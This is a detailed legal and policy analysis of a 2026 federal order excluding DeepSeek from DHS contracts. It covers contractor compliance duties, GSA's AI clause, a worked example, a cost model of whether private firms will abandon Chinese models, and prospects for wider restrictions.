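The DHS version of the ban is otherwise nearly the same. Contractors must still search SAM.gov every three months and still don't need an audit. The 72-hour report must cover some new matters, such as whether a compliant alternative is available, but no longer has to explain how the contractor tried to keep the banned product out.

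The DHS text applies only to contracts that DHS awards, and its officers can choose whether to update the clause in older contracts. A company with contracts at three agencies could therefore have the old clause in one and the new clause in the others, with different deadlines, so it has to read each contract.

The FAR Council has also proposed requiring contractors to follow exclusions that a single agency makes for its own purchases under a related power in the 2018 law, if the agency names them in a solicitation or posts them in SAM.gov. An agency could then exclude other Chinese models, such as Qwen or Kimi, from particular purchases without waiting for the Secretary of Homeland Security to act.

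### Waivers and subcontractors

A contractor that wants to keep a banned product has to give its contracting officer details of the product and its reasons for keeping it. The officer decides whether to pursue a waiver and, in a competition for a new contract, can instead pick a bidder that doesn't need one. If the officer pursued a waiver for DeepSeek, the agency would have to ask CISA for an exception, but its 60 days to do so had probably expired before the order became public.

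Contractors must also put the substance of the clause into their subcontracts, including those for commercial products and services. A subcontractor then has the same duty to keep banned products out and report any it finds. It doesn't have to check SAM.gov every quarter, so it may rely on the main contractor to tell it about new orders.

This arrangement works well for a subcontractor that negotiates its terms, but less well for an AI service that a programmer signed up for with a credit card. The clause covers subcontracts and "other contractual instruments", and the latter could plausibly include an account with a model router. A small vendor is unlikely to persuade a router company to change its standard terms, so it may have to rely on settings that block DeepSeek or switch to a supplier that will accept the clause.

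### The cost of a false statement

Bidders also have to make a statement before a contract is awarded. Under 52.240-90, the provision that accompanies the new clause, a bidder represents that it has made a reasonable inquiry and doesn't propose to supply or use anything that an applicable FASCSA order bans. Submitting an offer counts as making this statement, with no checkbox or separate form. A bidder that can't truthfully make it must disclose the product.

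The most expensive risk is liability under the False Claims Act, a law against cheating the government out of money. A company that breaks it can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for every false claim, and each invoice may count as a claim. The government has to show that the company knew a statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. The falsehood must also have been material, meaning it could have affected the decision to pay. Employees can bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

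A company that makes an honest search and misses a DeepSeek component shouldn't be liable under that test. The risk is greater if an engineer knows that the product sometimes calls DeepSeek, the sales team bids without asking, and the engineer later leaves on bad terms. If the product worked well, the company could dispute how much money the government lost, but few small companies could comfortably afford the legal fees.

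Deliberately lying to a federal agency is also a crime, usually punishable by up to five years in prison. An agency can also debar a company, which stops it from winning federal contracts, often for up to three years. For a company that depends on federal work, debarment could be worse than the fine.

### How the Acronis order worked

The first published order, which the Director of National Intelligence issued against Acronis, shows how these duties can extend beyond the agencies an order names. The Director's orders don't automatically apply under the standard clause, so most civilian contractors could have concluded that this one didn't apply to them.

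The General Services Administration (GSA) soon changed that. GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts through which federal agencies buy commercial products. According to Morgan Lewis, GSA took Acronis products off GSA Advantage, its online shop for agencies, and announced that it would modify schedule contracts to remove them. It told contractors to check their catalogues, make sure they weren't using Acronis to perform a contract, and plan regular communication with their subcontractors.

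So an order about intelligence systems affected companies that sold office software to civilian agencies. Inside Government Contracts notes that nothing in the rules explicitly stops other agencies from adopting an order in this way. The Defense Department could presumably adopt the DeepSeek order too, so a defence contractor can't safely assume that the order will stay limited to the other department.

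The Acronis entry also gave contractors very little information. The National Law Review pointed out that the public order omitted the reasons, which the Director of National Intelligence had given Acronis privately. DHS has published its reasons for excluding DeepSeek, so a contractor can at least check whether a particular use creates one of the listed risks, although that doesn't settle whether the use is legal.

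### The contractor's other business

The ban on use applies only to work on the federal contract. If a company makes scheduling software for hospitals and for the Department of Veterans Affairs, the clause doesn't stop it from running DeepSeek in the hospital version or using it to write advertisements.

Congress went further in Section 889 of the defence law for fiscal 2019, which covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE and, for certain security purposes, video and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. One part keeps this equipment out of what contractors supply to the government. Another bars contractors from using it as a substantial or essential component of any system, even one unrelated to federal work. A contractor with a Huawei router in a warehouse that serves only private shops could be in breach.

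The DHS clause contains both kinds of ban. Section 889's rule on use is under a heading about prohibitions that apply "regardless of connection to contract". The paragraph on FASCSA orders is outside that heading and covers what a contractor provides or uses "as part of the performance of the contract". The drafters very likely meant the Section 889 rule to apply more broadly.

Even Section 889 has exceptions, such as for equipment that can't redirect users' traffic or expose its contents. Its wider rule on use doesn't pass down to subcontractors. After seven years, people still disagree about what "use" means. In June 2026 the FAR Council proposed to clarify that commercial sales, maintenance, testing, warranty services and employees' use of their own equipment don't individually count as use under Section 889. FASCSA orders have no comparable list.

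The uncertain cases for DeepSeek mostly involve things that a company shares between its federal and private work:

- A programmer uses DeepSeek to write part of a library that goes into both versions of a product. If the programmer charged the hours to the federal contract, this looks like use in performing it. If the company wrote the library two years before it bid, the answer depends more on which of the two readings of the order is right.
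- An accountant uses DeepSeek to draft the monthly invoice to the agency. The contract requires invoices, but nobody would normally call the accountant's software part of the service.
- An assistant that summarises every employee's email runs on DeepSeek. Some of the email comes from the agency. This is a harder case to defend than the invoice, especially if the messages go to DeepSeek's own servers.

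The definition of information technology excludes equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a Federal contract", which could plausibly protect the accountant. But the ban also covers any product or service from a banned supplier, so contractors can't safely rely on that exclusion.

After the government moved against the American AI company Anthropic, JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* recommended that contractors list their uses of Anthropic's technology in federal contracts, subcontracts and commercial operations, and plan either to stop using it or to isolate it. The same steps make sense for DeepSeek. Isolating it is legally sufficient if the isolation works, though a company may decide that one product is easier to manage than two.

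### Rules for defence and intelligence work

Companies not covered by the DHS order may face other restrictions. President Trump signed the defence law for fiscal 2026 on December 18, 2025, according to PilieroMazza's *The Weekly Update*. The law's provision on DeepSeek concerns the intelligence community's national security systems.

That provision may also affect companies. Under federal law, national security systems include those that contractors run for agencies, if the systems serve certain purposes, such as intelligence activities, or handle classified information. A company that operates an analysis system for an intelligence agency should therefore assume that the rule affects it. The definition excludes routine business systems such as payroll.

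The same law also appears to restrict Chinese AI more generally in the Defense Department's systems and contracts, which would fill much of the gap that the DHS order leaves. Defense contractors can't rely only on advice written for civilian contracts, because they have their own version of the new procurement rules, which the department's procurement policy office revised in July (Defense Pricing, Contracting, and Acquisition Policy, 2026).

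### GSA's clause on AI

GSA has written a separate contract clause on AI, 552.239-7001. It took effect on October 19, 2026, coincidentally the day DHS filed its DeepSeek notice. The clause can affect vendors that use Qwen or Kimi because it isn't limited to one company.

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was much stricter. It defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. According to Kramarczyk and Robbins in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the draft prohibited foreign AI components, including open-source data and research. This could have excluded a great many American products, since AI developers everywhere build on published foreign work.

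After complaints from industry, GSA published a revised draft in June. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the draft's move towards screening foreign ownership according to risk. But PSC objected that contractors would still have to pass duties on to the developers of open-weight models, which it called unworkable. The objection seems right, because a developer in Hangzhou that gives its weights away has no contract with an American vendor and no reason to sign one.

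GSA's final clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause does not apply if the contractor uses the model only in its internal systems. The FASCSA clause has no such exemption. The consulting firm that analyses public comments with DeepSeek might therefore break the FASCSA clause even if GSA's clause does not apply to it.

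GSA kept requirements on a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. Whether a contractor must pass them down to its suppliers depends on how open the model is:

- A **fully open model** has its design, weights, code and training data available for public inspection. Contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control terms down.
- An **open-LLM component** is a piece of free, open-source software that forms part of a language model system. It gets the same exception.
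- An **open-weight model** has public weights, but its developer hasn't published the corresponding training code and data. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that these models don't get the exception.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish weights for many of their models but not the full training data, so those models seem to fall into the last group. Many American open-weight models do too, although foreign control is less of a concern for them.

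GSA partly fixed the problem that PSC raised. Under the final definition, a subcontractor is a supplier that handles government data. If an American inference provider runs Kimi in Virginia, the provider is a subcontractor, but Moonshot isn't, because it never sees the data. The vendor can feasibly ask the provider to accept the terms. The vendor then has to satisfy the foreign-control requirements for a model of undisputed Chinese origin, and some vendors will probably decide that an American model is less trouble.

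Contractors become subject to the clause gradually. GSA planned to add it to schedule contracts through an update on November 6, and its officers could also add it to other GSA contracts. The clause is still a class deviation, and GSA intends to follow it with formal rulemaking, so the wording may change again.

### A worked example

Suppose a small software company in Colorado sells FEMA, the disaster agency within DHS, a program that summarises damage reports. The program sends each report to a model router, which normally picks an American model but can fall back on DeepSeek, running on an American inference provider's servers. FEMA issued the solicitation in January 2026 and awarded the contract in March, so the contract contains the new clause, 52.240-91.

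The company's lawyer reads about the order on Tuesday, October 20. She searches SAM.gov for "FASCSA order" and saves a dated copy of the results. If DeepSeek isn't listed, she emails the contracting officer and asks whether FEMA considers the order applicable. The answer may take weeks, so meanwhile she asks the engineers what they know.

An engineer finishes checking the router's logs at 5 p.m. on Friday, October 23. The program has processed 400,000 reports since March, and the router sent 900 of them, about 0.2%, to DeepSeek. The clause has no minimum amount, so the company must report that it used a DeepSeek model in performing the contract.

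The 72 hours include the weekend, so the report is due by 5 p.m. on Monday, October 26. The old clause allowed three business days, which would have given the company until Wednesday. The report should identify the DeepSeek model and the inference provider, explain what the router does, and mention that American models are available as replacements. The company can send what it knows on Monday and add details later.

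If the logs had shown no calls to DeepSeek, the company's position would be less clear. Nobody would have used the model, but the company would still have supplied a product that could run it, which the order probably covers. Filing a short report would be safer, since it takes little effort and makes it hard for anyone to accuse the company of hiding something.

The January solicitation came before the order, so the ban doesn't formally apply until FEMA modifies the contract. The company should still remove DeepSeek now, because otherwise FEMA has to remove the product. It is best to give the router a list of approved models, since a list of forbidden names could miss a derivative model released without "DeepSeek" in its name, or a new version that the router adds next month. An engineer should then test that the program waits or shows an error when every approved model is busy, rather than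 silently switching to another model.

The company also sells the program to insurers. It can legally leave the DeepSeek fallback in their version if it keeps the two configurations separate, though it may have commercial reasons to drop the model there too. To sell the program through GSA's schedule, it also has to comply with the AI clause. According to Will, that clause gives contractors seven calendar days to tell the government about changes that materially worsen a model's performance, truthfulness or safety guardrails. This duty is harder to meet if a router changes models by itself, which is another reason to keep the list of models fixed.

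In January 2027 the company bids for a second FEMA contract. This time the order predates the solicitation, so by bidding the company represents that it won't supply or use DeepSeek. If an engineer later turns the fallback on again to get through a busy weekend, that representation may still have been honest, but the company will be in breach of its contract and will have to report within 72 hours of finding out. It would be sensible to prevent any engineer from changing the list alone.

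## The argument that other companies will also hold back

The Star published *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* on October 24, 2026, five days after DHS filed its notice. Experts in the article suggested that the ban may have effects beyond government agencies and influence which models software firms, cloud providers and other businesses choose.

The experts' prediction is cautious, but it is broader than the order, because DHS excluded only DeepSeek and the prediction covers Chinese models in general. The prediction is also about adoption, so it could be right even if no company removed a model it already uses. A company that already runs DeepSeek might keep it, while a company that is still choosing picks something else.

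### The premises

A spillover is a change in the behaviour of companies that the order does not legally bind. The order might cause one through the duties of federal contractors. The following argument is a reconstruction of the experts' reasoning, and they may have had other reasons.

1. Companies that sell to both the government and private customers prefer to maintain one product.
2. Lawyers don't know exactly what the order covers, so they tell their clients to stay well clear of it.
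3. Companies with federal contracts ask their own suppliers whether they use DeepSeek.
4. Companies see the order as a sign that the government will restrict more Chinese models.
5. Replacements are good and cheap enough that giving up a Chinese model doesn't hurt much.

Any one of the first four could give a company a reason to hold back, but the company will act on it only if it can afford a replacement. If American models cost ten times as much for the same work, even a nervous company might accept the risk.

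### One version or two

Suppose a company sells a program that summarises documents to both private firms and federal agencies. It runs the program on DeepSeek because the best American alternative costs more. Now it has to get DeepSeek out of its federal work. Whether it also drops the model for its private customers depends on four yearly amounts:

- **S** is what the company saves by using the Chinese model for all its customers.
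- **P** is the part of S that it saves on private customers.
- **D** is the cost of maintaining a second version of the program without the Chinese model.
- **M** is the profit the company now makes on federal contracts, including whatever it saves there by using the Chinese model.

The company could keep DeepSeek everywhere and give up its federal customers, which would cost it M. It could maintain two versions, which would cost it the saving on federal work (S − P) plus D. Or it could drop DeepSeek everywhere and lose S.

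Dropping the model everywhere is the cheapest choice if the federal business is worth more than the whole saving (S < M) and a second version costs more than the Chinese model saves on private customers (D > P). The second condition simplifies from S < S − P + D.

Here are two invented vendors that each do 90% of their AI processing for private customers:

| Yearly amount | Large vendor | Small vendor |
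|---|---|---|
| Saving from the Chinese model (S) | $1.2m | $0.3m |
| Part saved on private customers (P) | $1.08m | $0.27m |
| Cost of a second version (D) | $0.8m | $0.8m |
| Federal profit at stake (M) | $5m | $5m |
| Cost of giving up federal sales | $5m | $5m |
| Cost of keeping two versions | $0.92m | $0.83m |
| Cost of dropping the model everywhere | $1.2m | $0.3m |

The large vendor should keep two versions, because that costs $280,000 a year less than dropping DeepSeek altogether. The small vendor should drop the model. It then loses $270,000 a year in savings on private customers, even though no law required it to change anything for them.

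The small vendor would do this even if it had no fear of DeepSeek or the government, because it processes too little text to justify a second version. D is largely a fixed cost, since testing a program on another model takes about as much work for fifty customers as for five thousand, while P grows with use. With these proportions, a second version becomes worthwhile when the total saving reaches about $890,000 a year.

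The result depends heavily on D, and $800,000 may well be too high an estimate. That would pay for perhaps three or four American software engineers. A vendor might need that many if it has to rewrite its prompts for another model, check the quality of two sets of answers, run separate servers and help customers with both versions. But if the program already uses a model router, the second version may be little more than a different list of approved models. If D were $50,000, two versions would cost the small vendor $80,000 a year rather than $830,000, and it would keep both as well.

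Some companies, such as Microsoft and Salesforce, already sell separate government editions of their cloud products, so leaving one model out of those editions adds little to their costs. The claim that vendors will prefer to sell one product is therefore most plausible for those big enough to have federal customers but too small to have built a separate edition for them.

The table leaves out the risk that an engineer might install the private version for a federal customer by mistake. If that mistake would cost the large vendor a year's federal profit, its $280,000 advantage from keeping two versions disappears once the chance of the mistake exceeds 5.6% a year. If the government debarred the company for three years, a chance of just under 2% a year would be enough. Those probabilities are plausible for a company that releases software every week, so some large vendors might drop the model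 too.

Cloud providers, which sell access to many models, can stop offering DeepSeek to federal customers and keep offering it to everyone else. The biggest American providers already keep separate data centres for government work, so they have little reason to remove it everywhere. But if one did, thousands of businesses would lose that way of using DeepSeek, whatever they thought of the order.

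### Cautious lawyers

DHS seems not to have defined "DeepSeek implementations", so lawyers can't rule out the broad reading, which covers products that DeepSeek helped to make. Most executives will have learned of the order from a headline or a short summary, and some of those describe it even more broadly. Gonzalez wrote that agencies had to remove "all technology built with it".

A lawyer advising a company on the ban has good reason to recommend dropping DeepSeek, even if she thinks the narrow reading is much more likely to be right. If she tells the client that the narrow reading is probably right and the government disagrees, the client may have to defend itself against a fraud claim. If she tells the client to drop DeepSeek and the narrow reading turns out to be right, the client will have spent more on AI than it needed to, and probably nobody will ever find out.

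Lawyers have already given this sort of advice about an American company. After the appeals court's ruling on Anthropic, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome listed steps contractors could take, including assessing whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. This was only advice to consider stopping, and it came from one firm and was meant for contractors, not companies in general. Still, if lawyers raise the possibility for one of the leading American developers, they will surely raise it for DeepSeek.

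The uncertainty could also last a long time. Law360 reported that the Anthropic ruling may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Defense Department. If they feel the same way about DHS, few will want to go to court over their right to use a Chinese model, and lawyers may remain unsure what the phrase means unless DHS explains it.

All this applies mainly to companies with federal work. The order gives a chain of dentists, for example, no duties under any interpretation of "implementations", so the chain's lawyer doesn't need to know what the word means.

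### Questions from customers

The order can still affect a company that has never sold to the government, if some of its customers have. Udinmwen points out that third-party implementations are very hard to track. The easiest way for a contractor to find them is to ask its suppliers.

A hypothetical start-up turns recordings of meetings into written notes. It has 300 customers, none of them government agencies, and saves $60,000 a year by using DeepSeek. Six of its customers are engineering firms with federal contracts, and together they pay it $400,000 a year. After the order comes out, each firm sends a questionnaire to all its software suppliers to find out whether any of their products use DeepSeek.

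Legally, the engineering firms only need to keep DeepSeek out of their federal work. They could limit their question to that work, but then someone would have to find out which meetings concerned which contract. The start-up would probably rather switch models so that it can answer no than explain this to six purchasing departments.

Questions from purchasing departments are probably the main way the order could affect companies without government customers, since a department can send the same question to hundreds of suppliers with almost no effort.

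Companies with government ties were wary of DeepSeek long before the order. In January 2025, within days of the chatbot's sudden success, Nadir Izrael of the security firm Armis said that "hundreds" of companies, particularly those associated with governments, had worked to block it. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek’s AI Restricted by ‘Hundreds’ of Companies in Days* (2025) reports that the companies were Armis clients, who feared leaks to the Chinese government and thought DeepSeek's privacy safeguards were weak.

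This supports the idea that ties to government make a company more careful, but it also means the order has less left to change, because many of the most cautious companies had already acted 21 months earlier. Those companies mostly blocked the chatbot on employees' laptops, which doesn't remove a DeepSeek model from a supplier's product.

### The order as a sign of more to come

A company with no federal connections might still hold back if it expects the government to go further, and there is some reason to expect that. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* cites an Axios report that officials hoped procurement rules, threats of trade blacklisting and public pressure would lead American firms to drop the models on their own. Axios published that report on July 20, four days before the date on the DHS order.

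On the other hand, Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration had held off blacklisting DeepSeek in June to avoid friction with Beijing. The Chinese government also proposed its own limits on exports of certain advanced AI models the week before the DHS notice, according to Chan (2026) in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*. An American company could therefore lose access to future Chinese models even if Washington did nothing more.

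Suppose a Chinese model would save a company $200,000 over the next year, but a ban at the end of that year would force a rushed replacement costing $500,000. The Chinese model then has the lower expected cost if the chance of a ban is below 40%.

For many companies a replacement would cost far less than that. A company that reaches the model through a router or an inference provider may be able to switch in a few days. A cheap, quick switch makes it easy to drop a Chinese model now, but it also makes it safe to keep using one while that is legal and leave only if the law changes.

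The fear of further restrictions should matter more to a company whose work is tied to a particular model, for example because it has trained the model further on its own data or had a regulator approve a product that contains it. A bank that spent a year on such a project could lose much of that work if the model were restricted, so it might sensibly choose an American model from the start.

### Avoiding DeepSeek or avoiding all Chinese models

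A company that drops DeepSeek can replace it with another Chinese model. Most of the reasons for holding back apply much more strongly to DeepSeek than to Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi.

The large vendor in the table keeps two versions because the American alternative would cost it $1.2 million more a year. If its federal customers accepted Qwen and switching cost only $200,000 a year, a second version would no longer make sense, and the vendor would replace DeepSeek with Qwen for all its customers. DeepSeek would lose a large customer, but Chinese developers as a group would keep the business.

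Federal customers might not accept Qwen because of the foreign-control requirements in GSA's AI clause. A vendor subject to that clause might then use an American model in the federal version of its product and the cheapest suitable model, Chinese or not, in the version it sells to private companies.

Only the expectation of further restrictions is a direct reason to avoid every Chinese developer. Lawyers' worries about the phrase "DeepSeek implementations" mostly concern DeepSeek and models derived from it. The effect of customers' questions depends on their wording. A supplier that uses Kimi can truthfully say that it doesn't use DeepSeek, but not that it uses no Chinese AI. A cautious purchasing department may prefer to ask about any Chinese AI, because that question won't need updating after the next ban.

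So the argument supports a prediction about DeepSeek more strongly than it supports the one in The Star. Anyone who checks these predictions later needs to check them separately, because a fall in DeepSeek's use could simply mean that its customers had switched to Alibaba and Moonshot.

### Objections

**Most companies have no federal sales.** The United States has about six million businesses with employees, and only a small minority hold federal contracts. For the rest, M is zero, so they have no reason to calculate whether to keep one version or two. A game studio with no federal contracts, for example, can keep using DeepSeek to write dialogue.

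The ban can still affect some of these companies, because they sell to contractors or buy their AI from software firms that do. If the small vendor in the table drops DeepSeek, its private customers stop using the model too, perhaps without knowing they had used it. Contractors also include many of the country's largest companies, so they probably account for a larger share of AI use than of companies. This doesn't apply to many start-ups, which have neither federal customers nor suppliers who care about the order, and which are often the companies for which a cheap model matters most.

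A well-informed company that runs the model on its own American servers might conclude that DHS's main concern, which is about data, doesn't apply to it.

The objection is right about the data, but self-hosting doesn't help a contractor, since the order probably covers self-hosted copies too. It may not help the start-up with the questionnaire either, if the form only allows a yes or no answer. Self-hosting also doesn't remove the weaknesses in the model's behaviour. But the objection is strong for a company with no federal links, because the company can test for those weaknesses and decide for itself.

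TechCentral.ie reports that Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, and Shopify, the e-commerce company, have used other Chinese models to cut costs, namely Qwen 3, Kimi 2.7 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2. Both are large public companies with plenty of legal advice, so their use of these models makes it harder to believe that a Chinese origin alone deters big companies. This isn't evidence of how they reacted to the order.

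The order names only DeepSeek. If DHS had wanted to warn companies against using Qwen and Kimi, it could have asked the council to recommend against them too.

However, DHS targeted only DeepSeek, and its complaints about data would also apply to Alibaba and Moonshot. A company could reasonably infer that DeepSeek came first because it was the most famous, and that the government will take years to act against another developer, since officials had published only one previous order under the 2018 law. The objection therefore weakens the case for avoiding all Chinese models but doesn't remove it.

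### What Chinese commentators expect

Commentators in the Chinese press mostly predict that the ban will raise American costs and do little lasting damage to Chinese AI. Three of the outlets that published these predictions, the Global Times, China Daily and Beijing Review, are state media. They have an interest in presenting American bans as expensive and futile, but the predictions could still be right.

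The most detailed predictions come from Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst. In the Global Times article *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), Ma expects the order to raise AI costs substantially for government agencies and their contractors. This is doubtful for the agencies, because there is little public sign that they used DeepSeek much. It is more plausible for contractors, but their losses need not exceed the cheapest of the three choices calculated above, which was $920,000 a year for the large vendor and $300,000 for the small one.

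Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told the same paper that earlier American restrictions had failed to stop Chinese technology from spreading and had hurt American innovation. As support, the article cites Intel, which asked for an exception to a ban on foreign-made robots because replacing its current machines would take years. Intel is a poor comparison for most DeepSeek users, because a software company can often switch to another company's model over a weekend.

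*As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026), an article in Beijing Review, gives a better example. By mid-2026, Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up that makes AI assistants, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on the combined salaries of more than two dozen employees. It moved to DeepSeek-V4 and cut the cost of running its AI by 90%, which its founder, Flo Crivello, called "a very, very simple business decision". If a company saving millions of dollars this way had federal customers, it could easily afford a second version of its product for them.

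Li also reports that 179 American technology founders and companies wrote to the White House in July, asking it to preserve access to open-weight models, including foreign ones. They warned that broad restrictions would raise their costs and leave them dependent on a few large suppliers. The signatories were self-selected, so they can't represent American business as a whole. But companies that lobby to keep access to a model are unlikely to stop using it because of an order that doesn't apply to them.

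The analysts in China Daily's *US should not politicize tech, say experts* (2026) said more generally that the growing use of restrictions against Chinese technology companies could increase uncertainty for businesses. They meant this as a criticism, but that uncertainty is also one way the order could deter American companies.

The Chinese commentators agree with the experts more than their tone suggests. Ma argues that Washington is using procurement bans, limits on defence supply chains and congressional investigations to raise the compliance costs and political risks of using Chinese models. Axios described a very similar strategy. In July, after the Axios report, another Global Times article, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), quoted Chinese experts who thought even a wider ban would not halt China's technological progress.

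Ma predicts that the ban will have limited impact on adoption around the world. He argues that the US government can keep the models out of federal agencies but can't contain their wider use, because anyone can download the weights. Even if he is right, the ban could still have a considerable effect inside the United States. For example, a software company in Ohio could give up DeepSeek to keep its federal customers while a bank in Brazil goes on using it.

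## The prospect of wider restrictions on Chinese models

A company that builds a product on a Chinese model in late 2026 may still be selling it in 2029, so it has to consider possible future rules as well as the DHS order. Officials and members of Congress discussed many such rules in 2026, but few would forbid private companies from using a Chinese model. Most would limit either what Americans can sell to Chinese developers or what the government can buy.

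### What the Entity List would and wouldn't stop

Officials considered adding DeepSeek to the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist. American suppliers need a licence to sell to a company on the list, and these licences are hard to get. Stan reports that in 2025 the panel of officials approved listing both DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. A listing normally follows such an approval, so the administration's decision to hold off was unusual.

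The list controls exports. If Commerce added DeepSeek, an American company would need a licence to send it chips or any other goods, software or technology under US export control. The listing would not by itself forbid Americans to receive something from DeepSeek. An Ohio insurer that had downloaded the weights could go on using them, and an American inference provider could keep running them in Virginia, because neither sends DeepSeek anything.

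Customers of DeepSeek's own API would be in a more awkward position. Sending DeepSeek an insurance claim wouldn't transfer controlled technology, but sending it a chip designer's prompt might. Many companies also avoid listed firms altogether because that's simpler than asking a lawyer about each transaction.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a listing as effectively cutting off US access without a licence. That seems too strong for open weights, though nervous companies may act as if it were true. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on July 27, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that developers in the United States can use, copy, modify and distribute them. A later listing couldn't recall those copies, but it could weaken or delay Moonshot's next model, which matters to a company that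 expects to keep upgrading.

### The discussions after Kimi K3

Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models and cost less, and its release in July revived talk of a ban. According to Axios, officials had considered four measures in 2025:

- Commerce could have put several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office could have published a warning about the developers, which would have discouraged companies from using their models without forbidding it.
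- The president could have ordered that US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce could have used its powers over domestic supply chains to restrict Chinese open models.

Officials who feared stifling innovation killed all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left the government, and Axios' sources thought a ban was gaining support again.

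The proposed rule for hosts would probably have affected private companies most. Hidden behaviour in a model is hard to rule out, so a careful inference provider would have had to accept an unknown liability or drop the model for all its customers.

The administration soon settled on a narrower public position. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft. Sanctions could be much more restrictive than an Entity List designation. The strictest forbid Americans to do any business with a company, which would end payments for its API, but their effect on free downloads is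 less clear.

Axios published that story on July 24, the date on the DHS order.

Other statements suggested that wider restrictions were less likely. A White House official dismissed reports of a ban as "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. In early August the White House finished a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly leaves released open models unrestricted. But the framework was not meant to address Chinese developers, so it is only weak evidence that Chinese models were safe from restriction. A lobbyist told Axios that officials were still negotiating limits on access and procurement separately.

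### The September advisory

On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accuse the companies of exchanging millions of messages with American models since late 2024 and training their own models on the answers. Moonshot alone allegedly used 18 American models.

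The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists ways the agencies said the companies hid this: fraudulent accounts, requests sent through cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying details, and systems that switched to another route when a provider blocked the first. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a weaker claim than that it directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations.

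The advisory has no legal effect on an American company that uses Qwen or Kimi. Its recommendations are for American model providers and include sharing information about suspicious accounts and quietly giving suspected distillers altered answers. But its published accusation against all six companies could support listings or sanctions later. A general counsel who read it in September had reason to worry about Chinese models six weeks before DeepSeek's exclusion became public.

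### Bills in Congress and other government bans

Most of the bills in Congress concern what the government buys, but two could reach further.

| Bill | Date | What it covers | Possible effect on private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Hawley's decoupling bill | January 2025 | Chinese AI in general | Could end private use |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | February 2025 | DeepSeek on federal devices | None for private use |
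| No Adversarial AI Act | June 2025 | Federal use of AI from companies tied to China and other adversaries | Loss of federal sales |
| Representative Huizenga's bill | April 2026 | Chinese and Russian firms that improperly copy US models | Depends on the sanctions |
| China FIREWALL Act | October 1, 2026 | Federal use of restricted models and of software that relies on them | Loss of federal sales |
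| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | 2026 | Defence Department use of models from ten or more Chinese companies | Loss of defence sales |

None of these bills seems to have become law on its own. Hawley's is the broadest. It could effectively ban DeepSeek's models in the United States, according to Inside Global Tech, but it has sat in Congress since January 2025. Huizenga's would require the government to identify offenders and consider sanctions or blacklisting, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The executive branch can already impose either without a new law.

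Section 1651 probably has the best chance of becoming law, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. The section names companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, Baidu and Tencent (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). It also covers derivative models, including those that other developers substantially derive from a restricted model by distillation. DHS left the question of distilled models open. If section 1651 became law, a defence contractor would have to find out whether an American model had been trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

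By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators often drop or soften provisions that only one chamber wrote, so companies shouldn't treat the text as settled.

The Pentagon had already put Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, on its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, and from June 30 it could no longer give Alibaba contracts, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denied military ties and threatened to sue. The contract ban doesn't stop an ordinary US business from running Qwen, and Alibaba was not a major Pentagon supplier. But the listing, along with GSA's clause on AI and the restrictions on defence systems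 that Congress passed in December 2025, may still have frightened companies that sell to the Pentagon.

State bans are older and mostly concern the state's own equipment. New York's ban (February 10, 2025) and Virginia's (February 11) cover only DeepSeek. Texas's ban (January 31) covers AI apps affiliated with China in general, which shows that a government can ban such apps as a group. A software vendor could lose sales to those states, but its private customers aren't affected.

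### The security case for wider limits

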